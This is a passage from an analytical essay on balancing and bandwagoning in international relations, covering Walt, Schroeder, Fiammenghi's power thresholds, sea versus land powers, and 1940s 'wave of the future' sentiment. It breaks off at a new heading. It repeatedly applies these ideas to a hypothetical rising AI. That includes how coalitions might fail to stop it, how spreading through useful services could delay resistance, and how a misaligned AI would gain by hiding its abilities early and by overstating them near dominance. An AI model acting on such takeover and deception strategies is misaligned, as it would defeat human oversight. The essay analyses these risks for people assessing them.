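Schweller faults Walt for studying only threatened states, but his own examples are mostly states that accepted a reward. He says little about states that refused one or resisted anyway, such as Brandenburg, which took the Dutch side in 1672, so his examples cannot show how often rewards work. Vasquez called his review of European history "cursory". Vasquez also took him to be saying that states bandwagon more often than they balance, but in 1994 Schweller said only that bandwagoning is more common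 than Walt and Waltz suggest. Schweller (1997) wrote that history clearly shows states doing both, and that the real question is under what conditions they choose one or the other.

Vasquez also made the broader complaint that realists could claim support from whatever states do, since balancing against power would confirm Waltz, balancing against threats would confirm Walt, and bandwagoning would confirm Schweller. Walt replied in *The Progressive Power of Realism* (1997) that disagreement among realists is no sign of decline. His reply is partly fair, because each theory can still fail separately. It would count against Schweller's if satisfied and unthreatened states often joined aggressors, or if dissatisfied states regularly turned down good offers and defended an order they disliked. Checking either possibility requires first identifying which states are satisfied.

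The political scientists Legro and Moravcsik went further in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?* (1999), arguing that Schweller's predictions depend mainly on what states want and that he has no consistent theory of where those wants come from. In Schweller's later book on the 1930s, for example, Germany's sudden rise depends on Hitler taking office in 1933 with his own peculiar idea of the national interest.

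Schweller replied in *Brother, Can You Spare a Paradigm?*, an exchange of letters by Feaver, Hellmann and colleagues. He pointed to a way of telling status-quo states from revisionist ones that he had already given in that book and that does not depend on the alliance itself. Status-quo states are usually those that won the last major war and shaped the peace. Revisionist states are typically those that lost it, or that have grown stronger since the victors divided the benefits.

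This rule fits the 1930s fairly well. Germany, Hungary and Bulgaria had all lost the First World War and wanted to overturn the settlement. But Austria had lost too, and Schweller classes it as a lamb. Italy and Japan had been on the winning side, and both joined Germany in 1940. Japan had at least grown stronger since the peace, while Italy was disappointed with its share of the spoils. If the rule is widened to include disappointed winners, it excludes very few states. It also fails to explain changes over time, because Germany was as much a defeated state in 1925, when it signed a treaty accepting its western borders, as it was in 1935. Louis XIV is another exception, because he went to war for more even though France had done well out of the settlements of 1648 and 1659.

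A better measure would combine the rule with evidence from before the crisis, such as formal claims to a neighbour's land or aims that leaders stated in private. Hungary's claims on Czechoslovakia were public long before Hitler satisfied some of them in 1938 and 1939, so an observer in 1935 could have identified Hungary as a likely follower. Such rough estimates could distinguish a state with a large grievance from one with none, but probably not a score of −1 from a score of +1, which is the difference between a lamb and a jackal.

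One of Schweller's forecasts tests how well he could judge states' interests in advance. He argued that after 1815 the great powers all accepted the new order and stopped balancing against one another, until France became dissatisfied and the Crimean War began. In 1994 he expected something similar, because the major powers seemed to be coming to agree on an acceptable status quo. But Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. If the Cold War counts as a major war, the marker from his later book would have worked better, because it would have identified Russia as the power most likely to want the settlement changed.

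## Which side have threatened states usually taken?

After the Second World War, threatened states in the regions Walt surveyed allied against the source of danger much more often than with it. The historian Paul Schroeder reviewed European politics from 1648 to 1945 and concluded that most states under serious threat did not try to balance against it. Many hid, joined the stronger side or looked for another way out. The two findings conflict less than they seem, because Walt mainly compared alliances against a threat with alliances that joined it, while Schroeder also looked at states that made no alliance.

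### Walt's survey of the Middle East

In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt examined the alliances that Middle Eastern states made with one another and with the superpowers between 1955 and 1979. He classified each choice using his own threat-based definitions. According to Slantchev's (2001) review of the book, Walt found that external threats were the most common cause of alliances, and that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning. The superpowers chose partners to balance against each other. The regional states cared little about the global balance and mostly wanted help against a neighbour.

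Arab states both joined and opposed Egypt under Gamal Abdel Nasser. In 1955 Iraq joined the Baghdad Pact, a defence treaty with Turkey, Iran, Pakistan and Britain. Syria and Saudi Arabia feared the pact and allied with Egypt. Jordan was more vulnerable, and Nasser used the popularity of Arab nationalism to intimidate its government into accepting his leadership. But his success made Egypt look more dangerous than Iraq, and in 1957, with American encouragement, Saudi Arabia and Jordan broke with him and allied with Iraq. By 1962 Egypt had run propaganda campaigns against most other Arab governments and was isolated.

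Jordan's brief submission to Nasser fits Walt's definition of bandwagoning. Syria's 1958 merger with Egypt, which formed the United Arab Republic, is harder to classify. The year before, the United States believed that Syria was turning communist and pressed Iraq, Turkey and Jordan to mobilise against it. Joining the most powerful Arab leader looks like bandwagoning, but Syria may have wanted protection from its neighbours, which would make the merger balancing. The classification depends on which threat worried the Syrians most.

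Walt also asked whether states allied with governments that shared their ideology. He found a modest association, strongest between the superpowers and their clients. Arab governments readily dropped ideological commitments when other interests were in danger. Pan-Arabism, the movement to unite the Arabs in one state, divided its supporters because unity under one leader meant the others would lose their independence.

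Alliances can also make states appear to resist more than they do. Most Arab governments regarded Israel as an enemy, but for years they failed to combine effectively against it. During the War of Attrition, which Egypt fought against Israel at the end of the 1960s, Egypt, Jordan, Syria and Iraq set up a joint Eastern Command. This was formally a balancing alliance, but Egypt's three partners largely passed the buck, leaving the fighting to Egypt. The command dissolved in 1970 because of hostility between Iraq and Syria.

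The proportion of balancers also depends on the unit being counted. The Eastern Command was one alliance, but it involved four national decisions and six pairs of allies. If a survey contained this alliance and four treaties, each between a weak state and a threatening neighbour to which it submitted, balancing would make up 20 per cent of the alliances, 50 per cent of the decisions by threatened states and 60 per cent of the allied pairs. Percentages from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same unit.

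Conditions in the Middle East also favoured balancing. In his review essay *Alliances, balance, and stability*, Glenn Snyder (1991) noted Walt's observation that the region was a group of rival states inside a world of two superpowers. Its governments preferred a superpower's support to an alliance with a neighbour, and the United States and the Soviet Union were competing to provide that support. A threatened state could therefore usually find a strong ally, and Walt expected more bandwagoning where allies were unavailable. His result would apply best to people facing a rising AI if some government or company strong enough to protect them were still competing with that AI.

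### Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan

In *Testing theories of alliance formation*, his 1988 study of Southwest Asia, Walt followed the alliance policies of four states over several decades. He concluded that they responded to the most threatening state rather than the most powerful one. Four states are a small sample, and his evidence comes more from the details of each decision than from a count of cases.

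The most striking case is Iran, which made several concessions to the Soviet Union in 1946 and later reversed them. Soviet troops had stayed in northern Iran after American and British forces left, and separatists had set up governments in Azerbaijan and the Kurdish region. Iran's prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, refused Stalin's offer of a partial withdrawal. He then agreed to give the Soviet Union oil rights, subject to approval by a new parliament, which Iran could not elect until Soviet troops had gone. In August he invited three members of the communist Tudeh Party into his cabinet. He expelled them in October, and the government then restored its authority in Azerbaijan. The new parliament later rejected the oil agreement.

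Qavam and the Shah did this without a firm promise of American protection. In August and September they asked repeatedly what help the United States would give, and the ambassador answered cautiously. Washington announced a sale of military equipment only after the communists had left the cabinet. Several historians nonetheless give the ambassador much of the credit, because he privately urged the Iranians to act. If they are right, encouragement from a distant power mattered even without a guarantee.

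In August 1946, Iran appeared to be giving way to the Soviet Union, a much stronger neighbour, but by the end of the year it was clearly balancing. Some of Prime Minister Qavam's concessions may have been a way of gaining time. Scholars who classify states early in a crisis may therefore count too many as bandwagoning.

Turkey also faced Soviet demands in 1946, for joint control of the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. It refused and said it would fight, alone if necessary, although some American officials doubted this. A few years later it applied to join NATO, and Britain and France at first turned it down. Turkey had moved towards the Allies late in the Second World War, when Germany was losing. Walt argued that it was already seeking British and American support against the Soviet Union. This is plausible given what Turkey did next, though it could easily have wanted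 to join the winning side as well.

Pakistan's leaders mainly feared India. They allied with the United States in the 1950s to get help against it, and in the 1960s they drew close to China, which had just defeated India in a border war. India took weapons from both superpowers, receiving $92 million worth from the United States between 1962 and 1965 and $130 million worth from the Soviet Union between 1962 and May 1964. Neither country chose sides in the way a simple theory of two Cold War camps would suggest.

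Cases like these led Walt to relax his original division between balancing and bandwagoning. Snyder noted that Walt came to describe them as ideal types that actual behaviour only approximates. Walt thought a state could align with one side and still keep cordial relations with the other. The Shah of Iran did this in the 1960s, improving relations with the Soviet Union while remaining an American ally. After the United States failed to help Pakistan in its 1965 war with India, he reportedly concluded that it would not help Iran either.

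### Hiding and other responses in Europe

Schroeder made his main criticism of Waltz in a 1994 article, *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory*. He examined how states dealt with threats in the major European conflicts from the end of the Thirty Years' War to the end of the Second World War. He found that, besides balancing, states hid, joined the stronger side or tried to "transcend" the conflict by seeking a solution in law, agreed rules or common institutions. In a passage that Vasquez quotes, Schroeder wrote that "in the majority of instances" states did not meet crucial threats with self-help, by which he chiefly meant balancing.

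*History vs. Neo-realism* (Elman, Elman and Schroeder 1995), an exchange of letters about Schroeder's article, discusses many of his cases. During a crisis between Austria and Prussia in 1785, the smaller German states were too weak to stop either by force, and some of them appealed to international law and tried to form their own union. When Peter the Great of Russia defeated Sweden in the early eighteenth century, smaller powers joined him, mainly to get a share of the Swedish empire. In the late seventeenth century, Austria was more interested in taking land from the Ottomans than in restraining France. Even William III, the ruler of England and the Dutch Republic who led the opposition to Louis XIV, made a deal with Louis to divide the Spanish inheritance.

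Schroeder's conclusion is a historian's judgement. He did not list every threatened state and classify its response, so "the majority" is not an exact count. His critics nevertheless accepted much of his conclusion. Colin and Miriam Elman, political scientists who defended the broader approach to which Waltz's theory belongs, called his finding that states in the aggregate do not balance important and agreed that it was a problem for Waltz.

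The Elmans disputed what the finding meant. They defined self-help as anything a state does to protect its own security, including hiding or joining the stronger side. Schroeder's history supports their approach under that definition, but not under his own narrower one. The Elmans also argued that Waltz expects balancing to fail sometimes when there are several great powers, as it did before both world wars, which may protect the theory but does not show that more states balanced.

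Powerful states sometimes fail to respond too. Vasquez cites case studies edited by Richard Rosecrance and Arthur Stein, who found that Britain in 1938, the United States in 1940 and the Soviet Union in 1985 did not meet strong external challenges, partly because of domestic politics. Weakness is therefore not the only reason states respond poorly. Because these cases were selected, they can't be used to estimate how often great powers fail to respond.

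### Great powers with more than one enemy

Mathias Frendem's Oxford dissertation, *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems* (2016), offers an explanation for some of this variety. Frendem studied European great powers between 1683 and 1913 and argued that a state on the continent faces two kinds of danger. One is a potential hegemon, a state strong enough that it might come to dominate all the others, which could leave them defenceless. The other is ordinary neighbours, which can also do great harm, as when Austria, Prussia and Russia divided all of Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795.

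Opposing the potential hegemon uses soldiers and money that a state may need against its neighbours, and it gives those neighbours a chance to ally with the hegemon. Joining the hegemon gives protection against the neighbours but makes domination more likely. Frendem therefore expects a great power to compare the two risks. Suppose a state thinks balancing would bring a 40 per cent chance of a disastrous attack by a neighbour, and joining a 10 per cent chance of domination. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it should join. If the neighbour were friendly and the first risk fell to 5 per cent, it should balance. When both risks are high, Frendem expects a great power to mix the two strategies.

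He reports strong support for this theory from statistical tests and case studies. It could also explain why Austria had little interest in restraining France, since an Ottoman army besieged Vienna in 1683. Schroeder emphasised Austria's wish to expand in the same region, so the two scholars could agree on where Austria sent its armies and still disagree about whether it acted from fear or ambition. The period Frendem studied also ends just before the First World War, which leaves out the two largest coalitions against Germany.

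In Frendem's theory, a state may join a dangerous power because it has another enemy to worry about. Sweeney and Fritz (2004), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, instead explain great-power alliances by the states' interests, which is closer to Schweller's view. If two great powers want the same things, the weaker may ally with the stronger without fearing it or expecting plunder. A scholar who looks only at relative power would count that as bandwagoning, even though the weaker state has given up nothing.

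Past relations can also matter. Rudkevich (2014), in *Correlates of political alignment*, built a dataset of every potential intervention in existing wars, lesser military disputes and sanctions. He found that leaders consistently returned the support or opposition they had received in the past, and rarely changed sides between conflicts. They were more willing to return help that was unmistakable and had required sacrifice from the giver. They also avoided supporting leaders of unstable or unrepresentative states, who were less likely to be able to return the favour.

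Because Rudkevich started from potential interventions, his dataset includes states that could have taken part but stayed out. His result also suggests that many states that appear to be choosing between the strong and the weak are continuing old friendships and quarrels. If a state supports the same partner in five conflicts in a row, a survey may record five decisions, but we learn less from them than from five decisions by unrelated states.

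### Which disagreements are about facts?

Walt and Schroeder partly disagree about the facts. If balancing were as dominant in European history as it was in the postwar Middle East, Schroeder should have found many more coalitions against leading powers than he did. States may have behaved differently in the two settings, since the superpowers offered threatened governments a kind of protection that few small states had in earlier centuries. Snyder also thought the 1930s did not support Walt's thesis, though he considered the decade hardly typical.

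In other cases they could agree on what happened and still classify it differently. England joined the coalition against Louis XIV in the War of the Spanish Succession, but Schroeder argued that it did so for imperial, colonial and commercial gains. England counts as a balancer if states are classified by the side they took, but might not if they are classified by motive. The English could want both security and trade, so more archival research might never settle the matter.

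Changing what counts as a threat can also change whether an alliance is classed as balancing or bandwagoning. The Elmans suggested that a leader who joins a stronger foreign power might be balancing against rivals at home. This may explain particular alliances well, but it reclassifies them as balancing without any new evidence about which foreign power the leader joined.

### States that leave no alliance behind

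A survey of alliances leaves out states that balance internally and many that yield to a threat. Czechoslovakia surrendered its border regions to Germany in 1938 without becoming Germany's ally, and a state that yields in this way may never appear in the survey as a bandwagoner.

The effect can be large, as an invented example of 100 threatened states shows.

| Response | Number of states | In a survey of alliances? |
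|---|---|---|
| Ally against the threatening power | 30 | Yes |
| Ally with the threatening power | 10 | Yes |
| Make concessions without an alliance | 25 | No |
| Hide | 20 | No |
| Arm without allies | 15 | No |

The survey would find 40 alliances, 75 per cent of them balancing. Among all the threatened states, 45 per cent resisted, 35 per cent gave way and 20 per cent did neither. Balancing would still be the most common response, but by a much smaller margin.

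Strong states can also remove governments that oppose them, which makes resistance harder to see in later records. In the early 1950s Guatemala's president, Jacobo Árbenz, bought weapons from the Soviet bloc to counter an American effort to overthrow him. The effort succeeded in 1954, and the government that replaced him sided with the United States. A survey that began in 1955 would count Guatemala as friendly and miss the earlier government's resistance. Conquest has a similar effect, since a state that fights and disappears makes no further choices, while one that submits may be counted as a loyal ally for decades.

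Selection can also make surveys understate balancing. An aggressor that expects a state to find allies and fight may leave it alone and threaten a more isolated one. The states most inclined to balance would then be missing from a list of threatened states. It is therefore difficult to say whether surveys exaggerate balancing overall. That depends on how many states yielded quietly and how many escaped a threat because aggressors expected them to resist.

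### What weak states have done

In nearly every theory, weak states are the most likely to bandwagon, but Eric Labs concluded in 1992 that it was their last choice. His article, *Do Weak States Bandwagon?*, distinguished several ways for a small state to oppose a threat, including joining a coalition and fighting, or siding with the coalition but leaving the fighting to others. A survey may count both as balancing, although the second does much less to stop the aggressor.

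Schweller called Labs's conclusion misleading for the same reason he had criticised Walt's. Labs acknowledged leaving out states that joined to share in the spoils of conquest, and he concentrated on small states trying to keep what they had. His study therefore excluded small states that felt safe and wanted a neighbour's territory, like those that joined Peter the Great against Sweden. Labs's result is evidence that small states dislike submission, but it doesn't show how many would join a stronger state if offered enough in return.

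Weak states have chosen different policies, even when they mainly wanted to keep what they had. Iran and Turkey resisted the Soviet Union in 1946, although neither could have defeated it. Jordan accepted Nasser's leadership but abandoned him once it had other partners. The small German states of 1785 could not match Austria or Prussia, but they tried to protect themselves through law and a union rather than submit to either.

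*Why Weak States Balance* (Tsintsadze-Maass, 2020) compares the foreign policies of the fourteen former Soviet republics that are weaker than Russia, with detailed histories of Georgia and Kazakhstan. Both countries border Russia and are far weaker, yet Georgia sought to join NATO while Kazakhstan joined a military alliance led by Russia. The study tests whether the mobilisation of national identity explains such differences, since people who strongly identify with their nation may be less willing to accept another state's control.

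Statistical work has been slower to settle the question. *Revisiting the Bandwagoning Hypothesis* (Carter, 2022) observed that many theories about why weak states join revisionist powers had not yet been tested empirically. The publisher of Motin's *Bandwagoning in International Relations* describes the choice between balancing and bandwagoning as an unsolved problem.

The clearest pattern is that weak states have often resisted a dangerous neighbour when they could hope for support from another strong power, even without a firm promise of it. They have had much less room to resist where one power dominated the region. Walt treated Cuba and Nicaragua, which aligned with each other and the Soviet Union against the United States, as the obvious exceptions among America's weak neighbours. The Soviet Union was far away, and by 1987 American newspapers were reporting that Nicaragua was suffering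 because the Soviets were reluctant to spend more.

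## How strong must a rising power be before others stop resisting?

In regions that one power already dominated, weak states have had little chance to resist it. The same state might therefore oppose a rising power at first and join it later, once resistance looks hopeless. In Fiammenghi's theory, a state that grows stronger first becomes safer, then provokes opposition, and finally becomes so strong that its rivals have no choice but to join it.

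### The security curve

Fiammenghi plots a state's security, meaning its chance of survival, against its share of total power in the system. A weak state that gains strength becomes a more attractive ally. Its partners welcome the help, and its rivals do not yet think it dangerous enough to be worth organising against.

Other states' attitudes toward a rising state change once its coalition is strong enough to deter an attack. Further growth then does little for its allies but keeps increasing its control over them. Some allies leave, which encourages its enemies, and neutral states begin to worry about what would happen to them if it won. Beyond what Fiammenghi calls the security threshold, each gain in power makes the state less safe. If it keeps growing, it may reach the "absolute security threshold", where even a coalition of all its rivals could not defeat it. Its safety then increases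 again.

| Share of military capability | What other states tend to do | Effect of further growth on the rising state |
|---|---|---|
| Below about a third | Allies welcome its strength and rivals do little | Safer |
| From a third to 45–50 per cent | Allies leave, neutrals take sides and rivals combine | Less safe |
| Above 45–50 per cent | Rivals give up resisting | Safer again |

Fiammenghi judges that France in 1739 had never been more secure, though it was not overwhelmingly strong. In 1807 it was the strongest power in Europe and increasingly at risk. Germany was likewise much stronger but less secure in 1908 than in 1887, when Bismarck's treaties protected it.

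Fiammenghi calls one-third an initial approximation for land powers in Europe, admits that it may look arbitrary and expects later research to adjust it. At that threshold, opposition becomes likely but not certain. He thinks the threshold should be higher when there are only two great powers, and that scholars may have to estimate it separately for each international system.

The upper threshold has a firmer basis, because a state with more than half of all capability is stronger than everyone else combined. Fiammenghi lowers it to about 45 per cent because coalitions are hard to run. For a riser with 45 per cent to match opponents with 55, those opponents must be using only about 82 per cent of their strength. A coalition that could use only half its strength would lose to any riser with more than a third of all capability. Fiammenghi expects opposition to begin at that point, so balancing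 would start too late to work.

The speed of the rise matters too. Fiammenghi thinks the United States avoided a hostile coalition after the Cold War because the Soviet Union, its rough equal for decades, collapsed unexpectedly. The collapse put the United States past the upper threshold before anyone could respond. An AI whose capabilities jumped in a few months would also spend little time in the stage where opposition is both likely and useful.

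"No choice but to join" overstates the last stage, though, because a power can become too strong to defeat without winning over the states that dislike it. Fiammenghi lists China, Iran, Russia and Syria among the states that could not challenge American primacy, and none of them became an American follower.

### Why a few joiners matter most near the threshold

Suppose a rising power has 46 units of strength and the states opposing it have 54. The opposing states are stronger if they cooperate perfectly. If a state with 10 units then leaves the coalition and joins the rising power, the rising power leads 56 to 44. The balance shifts by 20 units because the coalition loses 10 and the rising power gains 10.

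The riser would lead by 46 to 44 even if the state merely stayed out of the conflict. Near the threshold, hiding can therefore decide the outcome almost as easily as bandwagoning can. Further from the threshold, the riser needs a much larger defection to take the lead.

| Riser's share | Strength that must join it to give it the lead | Strength that must stand aside to give it the lead |
|---|---|---|
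| 35 | More than 15 | More than 30 |
| 40 | More than 10 | More than 20 |
| 46 | More than 4 | More than 8 |
| 49 | More than 1 | More than 2 |

If the riser held 35 of the 100 units, a state with 10 could join it and the coalition would still lead by 55 to 45. If the riser held 60, it would not need the state. The state can therefore demand the most when the contest is close, which is also when the coalition has the most reason to keep it loyal. Members of a coalition with 54 units could hope to win, but if the state left, those remaining would hold only 44, and each might decide to make terms with the riser before the others did.

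These calculations depend on the joiners' total strength, so their number can mislead. Ten small states with 0.3 units each would raise the rising power's strength only from 46 to 49. If an AI were close to overpowering its opponents, a single company that controlled a tenth of the world's computing power might decide the outcome.

### Buying time in the dangerous stage

A rising power can try to get through the middle stage by weakening other states' will to resist. Fiammenghi describes three ways. It can hide its ambitions, as Hitler did when he said his aims were limited. It can appeal to an ideology or culture, as Philip of Macedon did by presenting himself as the heir of Greek civilisation. Or it can offer other states money, trade or protection, which Fiammenghi says worked for the United States when it sent aid to Western Europe after 1945.

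Payment is the most expensive of the three, and Walt's doubt about a dominant power's promises applies to it. Once the riser passes the upper threshold, its rivals can no longer punish it if it stops paying. Fiammenghi compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players cooperate today because each wants the other to cooperate tomorrow. Cooperation breaks down if one player can use its winnings to end the game.

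Suppose a rising power with 40 per cent of total strength pays its rivals every year to cooperate, and expects to pass 50 per cent in five years. Rivals who foresee this should expect the payments to end in the fifth year, so they should resist in the fourth, while they still can. A rising power that expects this has little reason to pay them in the third. If everyone reasons this way, the payments may never begin. Real governments rarely know the date so exactly, which may be why Louis XIV could buy so much cooperation before the coalition against him formed.

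### Armies provoke coalitions and navies attract allies

Fiammenghi took the figure of one-third from Jack Levy and William Thompson's 2005 study of the European great powers between 1495 and 1999. The study examined whether other great powers allied against the leading land power, and how this varied with its share of military capability. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson 2007) reports the result that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against leading land powers that were weaker.

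Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, asked the same question about the leading sea powers of the past five centuries and found the opposite relationship. As power at sea became more concentrated, hostile coalitions became fewer and smaller. Great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and the alliances with it were larger.

Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to what armies and navies can do. A large army can seize territory and depose a government. Sea powers have smaller armies and mostly want access to markets, so other great powers have less to fear from them. A continental state may even want the leading sea power's protection against a dangerous neighbour, or a share in the trade it organises. Some states also side with the sea power because they expect it to win a coming war and hope for spoils. So the great powers that sided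 with Britain or the United States had mixed motives, and Walt would count many of them as balancing against another state.

Fiammenghi declined to use the data on sea powers. Levy and Thompson treat Portugal and the Netherlands as leading powers in their day, and he finds it odd to expect coalitions against states that were far from dominating anyone. His objection is a good one for the early cases but weaker for nineteenth-century Britain, which he describes as a potential hegemon after 1815.

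The two studies also measure different things. A state with half the world's warships may have a much smaller share of the world's total military strength, so a threshold for navies would not be directly comparable to one for armies. Both studies concern great powers, but Indian and African rulers had much more reason than the Austrian emperor to fear Britain, whose trading stations in India grew into an empire.

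Still, the contrast suggests that people respond to what a power could do to them, not just to how strong it is. An AI that spread by providing cheap and useful services would look more like a sea power than an invading army. People could come to depend heavily on it without seeing a reason to resist. They might become alarmed only when it gained control of weapons, police or essential supplies, and by then its share of overall capability could already be large.

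### Eight cases outside modern Europe

Levy and Thompson doubted that their findings would hold outside the systems they had studied. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) tested the theory on eight cases that together span more than 2,000 years. They found no general tendency towards balance, and one state often came to dominate the rest, an outcome known as hegemony.

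*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007) collects the full case studies. They range from Assyria in the ninth century BCE to East Asia in the nineteenth century CE, and include ancient India, China, Greece and Rome, as well as the Americas before and after European conquest. The editors chose these cases because scholars had developed balance-of-power theory from European history, so more European evidence could not show whether it applied elsewhere.

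Wohlforth and colleagues argue that balancing has failed partly because states find it hard to act together, which encourages buck-passing, or leaving others to resist. In China, the state of Qin conquered its six remaining rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BCE. Qi, the last of them, stood aside while the other five fell, and then surrendered almost without a fight.

Qin's rivals also failed to copy the reforms that had made it strong. Qin had reorganised its population for farming and war in the fourth century BCE. Similar reforms elsewhere threatened nobles and officials whose support a ruler needed, so a government could see the danger from Qin and still find it too risky politically to respond.

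A third explanation is the riser's ability to absorb what it conquers. In 853 BCE a coalition that included Damascus and Israel fought Assyria at Qarqar and held it back for some years. A century later Assyria began turning defeated kingdoms into provinces, which supplied soldiers and taxes for the next campaign. In the earlier arithmetic, a riser with 35 units that conquers a state with 10 and can use all of its strength has 45 per cent of the total. If the war destroys half of the victim's strength, the riser has 42 per cent. Conquest brings a riser closer to the upper threshold, as willing joiners do, but only if the riser can govern what it takes.

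Finally, states could not always tell which power was the most dangerous. Around 200 BCE, Rhodes, Pergamum and Athens balanced against the nearest threat, Philip V of Macedon, by appealing to Rome for help. Rome defeated him, but their appeal had helped it become a larger threat to Greece than he was. Within about fifty years, Rome dominated Greece itself.

By contrast, the Greek cities that fought the Persian invasion of 480–479 BCE won, although there were only about thirty of them and Thebes and others sided with Persia. Few cities balanced, but the attempt at domination still failed, as Waltz's theory of outcomes would suggest.

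China was the dominant power in East Asia for most of the period from 1300 to 1900, and its neighbours generally accepted this without being conquered. Vietnam drove out a Chinese occupying army in 1427 and then resumed sending tribute to the Chinese emperor. Its rulers accepted a lower rank after showing that governing the country directly would be too great a burden for China. Submission was less dangerous for them than it had been for the kingdoms near Assyria, which could be eliminated.

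Eight cases are not enough to establish how often hegemony wins out over balancing. Two of the eight chapters in the companion book concern Rome, and great empires leave more records than failed attempts at empire. But the cases do refute the claim that balancing reliably stops a rising power everywhere. Balances sometimes returned later, as when the Babylonians and Medes destroyed the Assyrian capital in 612 BCE, though that was too late for Israel, which Assyria had abolished more than a century earlier.

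### When waiting pays better than choosing a side

Some of these states may have miscalculated, but standing aside can also be a sensible choice. Robert Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) uses game theory to model a situation in which one state can attack either or both of two others. If it attacks only one, the other can help the victim, help the attacker or wait. The survivors then have to deal with each other, so each state has to consider its position after the war as well as its chance of winning.

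A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the choice is hard. A has 40 units of strength, B and C have 30 each, and A attacks B. Assume each side's chance of winning equals its share of the strength in the fight, and the winners divide the loser's strength in proportion to their own.

- If C helps B, they have a 60 per cent chance of winning, after which C would hold 50 units. On average C ends up with 30.
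- If C helps A, they have a 70 per cent chance, after which C would hold about 43. The average is again 30.
- If C waits, it keeps its 30 and faces a winner that holds 70.

By this measure, C has no reason to prefer one policy to another. Joining the stronger side gives it a better chance of winning a smaller prize. Its choice therefore depends on factors that the example leaves out. Fighting wears down those who fight, which favours waiting. Allies who work well together may be stronger than the sum of their forces, which favours joining someone. A stronger partner may refuse to share, or attack C next, which makes B the safer ally.

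Powell found no general tendency to balance. In his model, states often did best by waiting, and sometimes by joining the attacker. This undermines the argument that concern for survival alone must lead states to oppose the strong. The model does not show how often real states wait, because its results depend on its assumptions about losses from fighting, alliances and the division of spoils.

Ruggiero (2023) combined a formal model with data on international disputes from 1816 to 2014. He estimated that countries bandwagon, so wars tend to draw in more participants when power is more unequal. Economic ties made potential joiners less willing to fight, which kept wars smaller but encouraged attacks, since an aggressor had fewer opponents to fear. His result need not contradict Levy and Thompson's finding for Europe, because most disputes involve no bid to dominate a continent. A state may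 join a strong power in a local quarrel even if it would oppose that power in a larger war.

### Nobody knows the shares exactly

All these thresholds depend on states knowing how strong the rising power is. *Balances of Power and European Great Power War* (Moul, 1985) discusses a theory in which nobody can measure power precisely, so near-equality encourages war. One likely reason is that both sides can then believe they would win.

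Scholars measure national power in several ways, which give somewhat different results. The standard index combines military spending and personnel with population, energy use and steel production. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes some alternatives. One counts only the resources left over after a country has met its people's basic needs. Another, by Carroll and Kenkel (2019), uses machine learning to estimate the probability that one country would defeat another. They found that the usual ratio of two countries' power, based on the standard index, predicted the outcomes of military disputes barely better than guessing.

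The figures are accurate enough to distinguish a great power from a minor one, but the difference between 45 and 50 per cent is well within their margin of error. Suppose a government believes that a rising power's share is equally likely to be anywhere between 41 and 51 per cent. The chance that the rising power is already too strong to resist is 10 per cent if resistance becomes futile at a 50 per cent share, and 60 per cent if it becomes futile at 45. Two governments with the same information could therefore reasonably choose opposite policies because they disagree about how well a coalition would fight.

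States often learn the true balance of power only from a war. In early 1940 the French and British armies looked roughly equal to the German army, but France asked for an armistice in June. In February 2022 many Western officials expected Kyiv to fall to Russia within days, but it held. Such surprises can change what other states do, even when the number of tanks and soldiers on each side hasn't changed.

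The thresholds are still useful despite this uncertainty, but states act on their beliefs about them, which a rising power can try to influence. In the middle stage of Fiammenghi's curve, it would gain by looking weaker than it is, because that delays opposition. Close to the upper threshold, it would gain by looking stronger, because that persuades opponents to give up early. A misaligned AI would have the same incentives, so an early display of modest abilities would be poor evidence that it was harmless. If it later claimed that it could no longer be stopped, the claim alone would give people little reason to believe they had lost.

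## Why did fascism and communism attract people as the coming thing?

The belief that a rising power will win can help it long before it is too strong to stop. In the 1930s and 1940s, many people in the democracies came to think that fascism or communism would replace liberal government whatever anyone did. Schweller thinks wave-of-the-future bandwagoning usually starts with charismatic leaders and dynamic ideologies, especially when they have had victories in war. But people who shared the belief responded to it in very different ways.

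### Anne Morrow Lindbergh's wave

The phrase "the wave of the future" became famous through a short book of that title that Anne Morrow Lindbergh published in October 1940. She was a successful author and the wife of the aviator Charles Lindbergh. France had surrendered in June, and German aircraft were bombing London.

Anne Morrow Lindbergh saw the war as a revolution. According to TIME's *Mrs. Lindbergh Speaks Out*, she counted England, France and the United States among the "Forces of the Past" and Nazism, fascism and communism among the "Forces of the Future". She thought the leaders of Germany, Italy and Russia had discovered how to use new social and economic forces.

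She did not endorse the cruelty of these governments, whose evils she called "scum on the wave of the future" and not the future itself. She thought the United States should stay out of a "hopeless 'crusade' to save civilization" and reform itself peacefully at home, not side with Germany. Staying out is closer to hiding than to bandwagoning, but it would still have helped Germany, because Britain needed American supplies to go on fighting. Her mother disagreed and campaigned for sending Britain all possible aid.

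R. H. Markham, a journalist and former minister who had lived for years in the Balkans, answered her in a booklet called *The Wave of the Past*. According to Cash's (1941) review of the booklet, *Wave of the Past*, Markham argued that Nazism was not new, because coercion, regimentation and contempt for the individual were as old as Sumer and Babylon. He added that nobody could declare democracy a failure when no country had yet fully tried it. His point about Nazism's age was a good answer to the claim that it was modern, but it did not show that Nazism would lose, since an old form of tyranny can still conquer a continent.

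The essayist E. B. White tried hard to be fair to the book. In a passage that Commonweal quotes, he wrote that its many "small and rather attractive truths" added up to "one big fallacy". The attitude behind it troubled him more. A month before the book appeared, in an essay that the Bush Center's *A Love Letter on Democracy and Freedom* quotes, he wrote that he felt sick when he found anyone "adjusting his mind to the new tyranny".

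Charles Lindbergh made the military case more bluntly, telling audiences in April 1941 that Britain was doomed. He had just joined the America First Committee, which opposed American entry into the war, and its membership then rose from 300,000 to 800,000, according to American Heritage's *1941 Fifty Years Ago* (1991). Many of the new members probably cared more about keeping their sons out of the war than about who would win. The committee disbanded within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor, when Germany still held most of Europe, so few of them can have wanted Germany to win.

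### Japan and the bus

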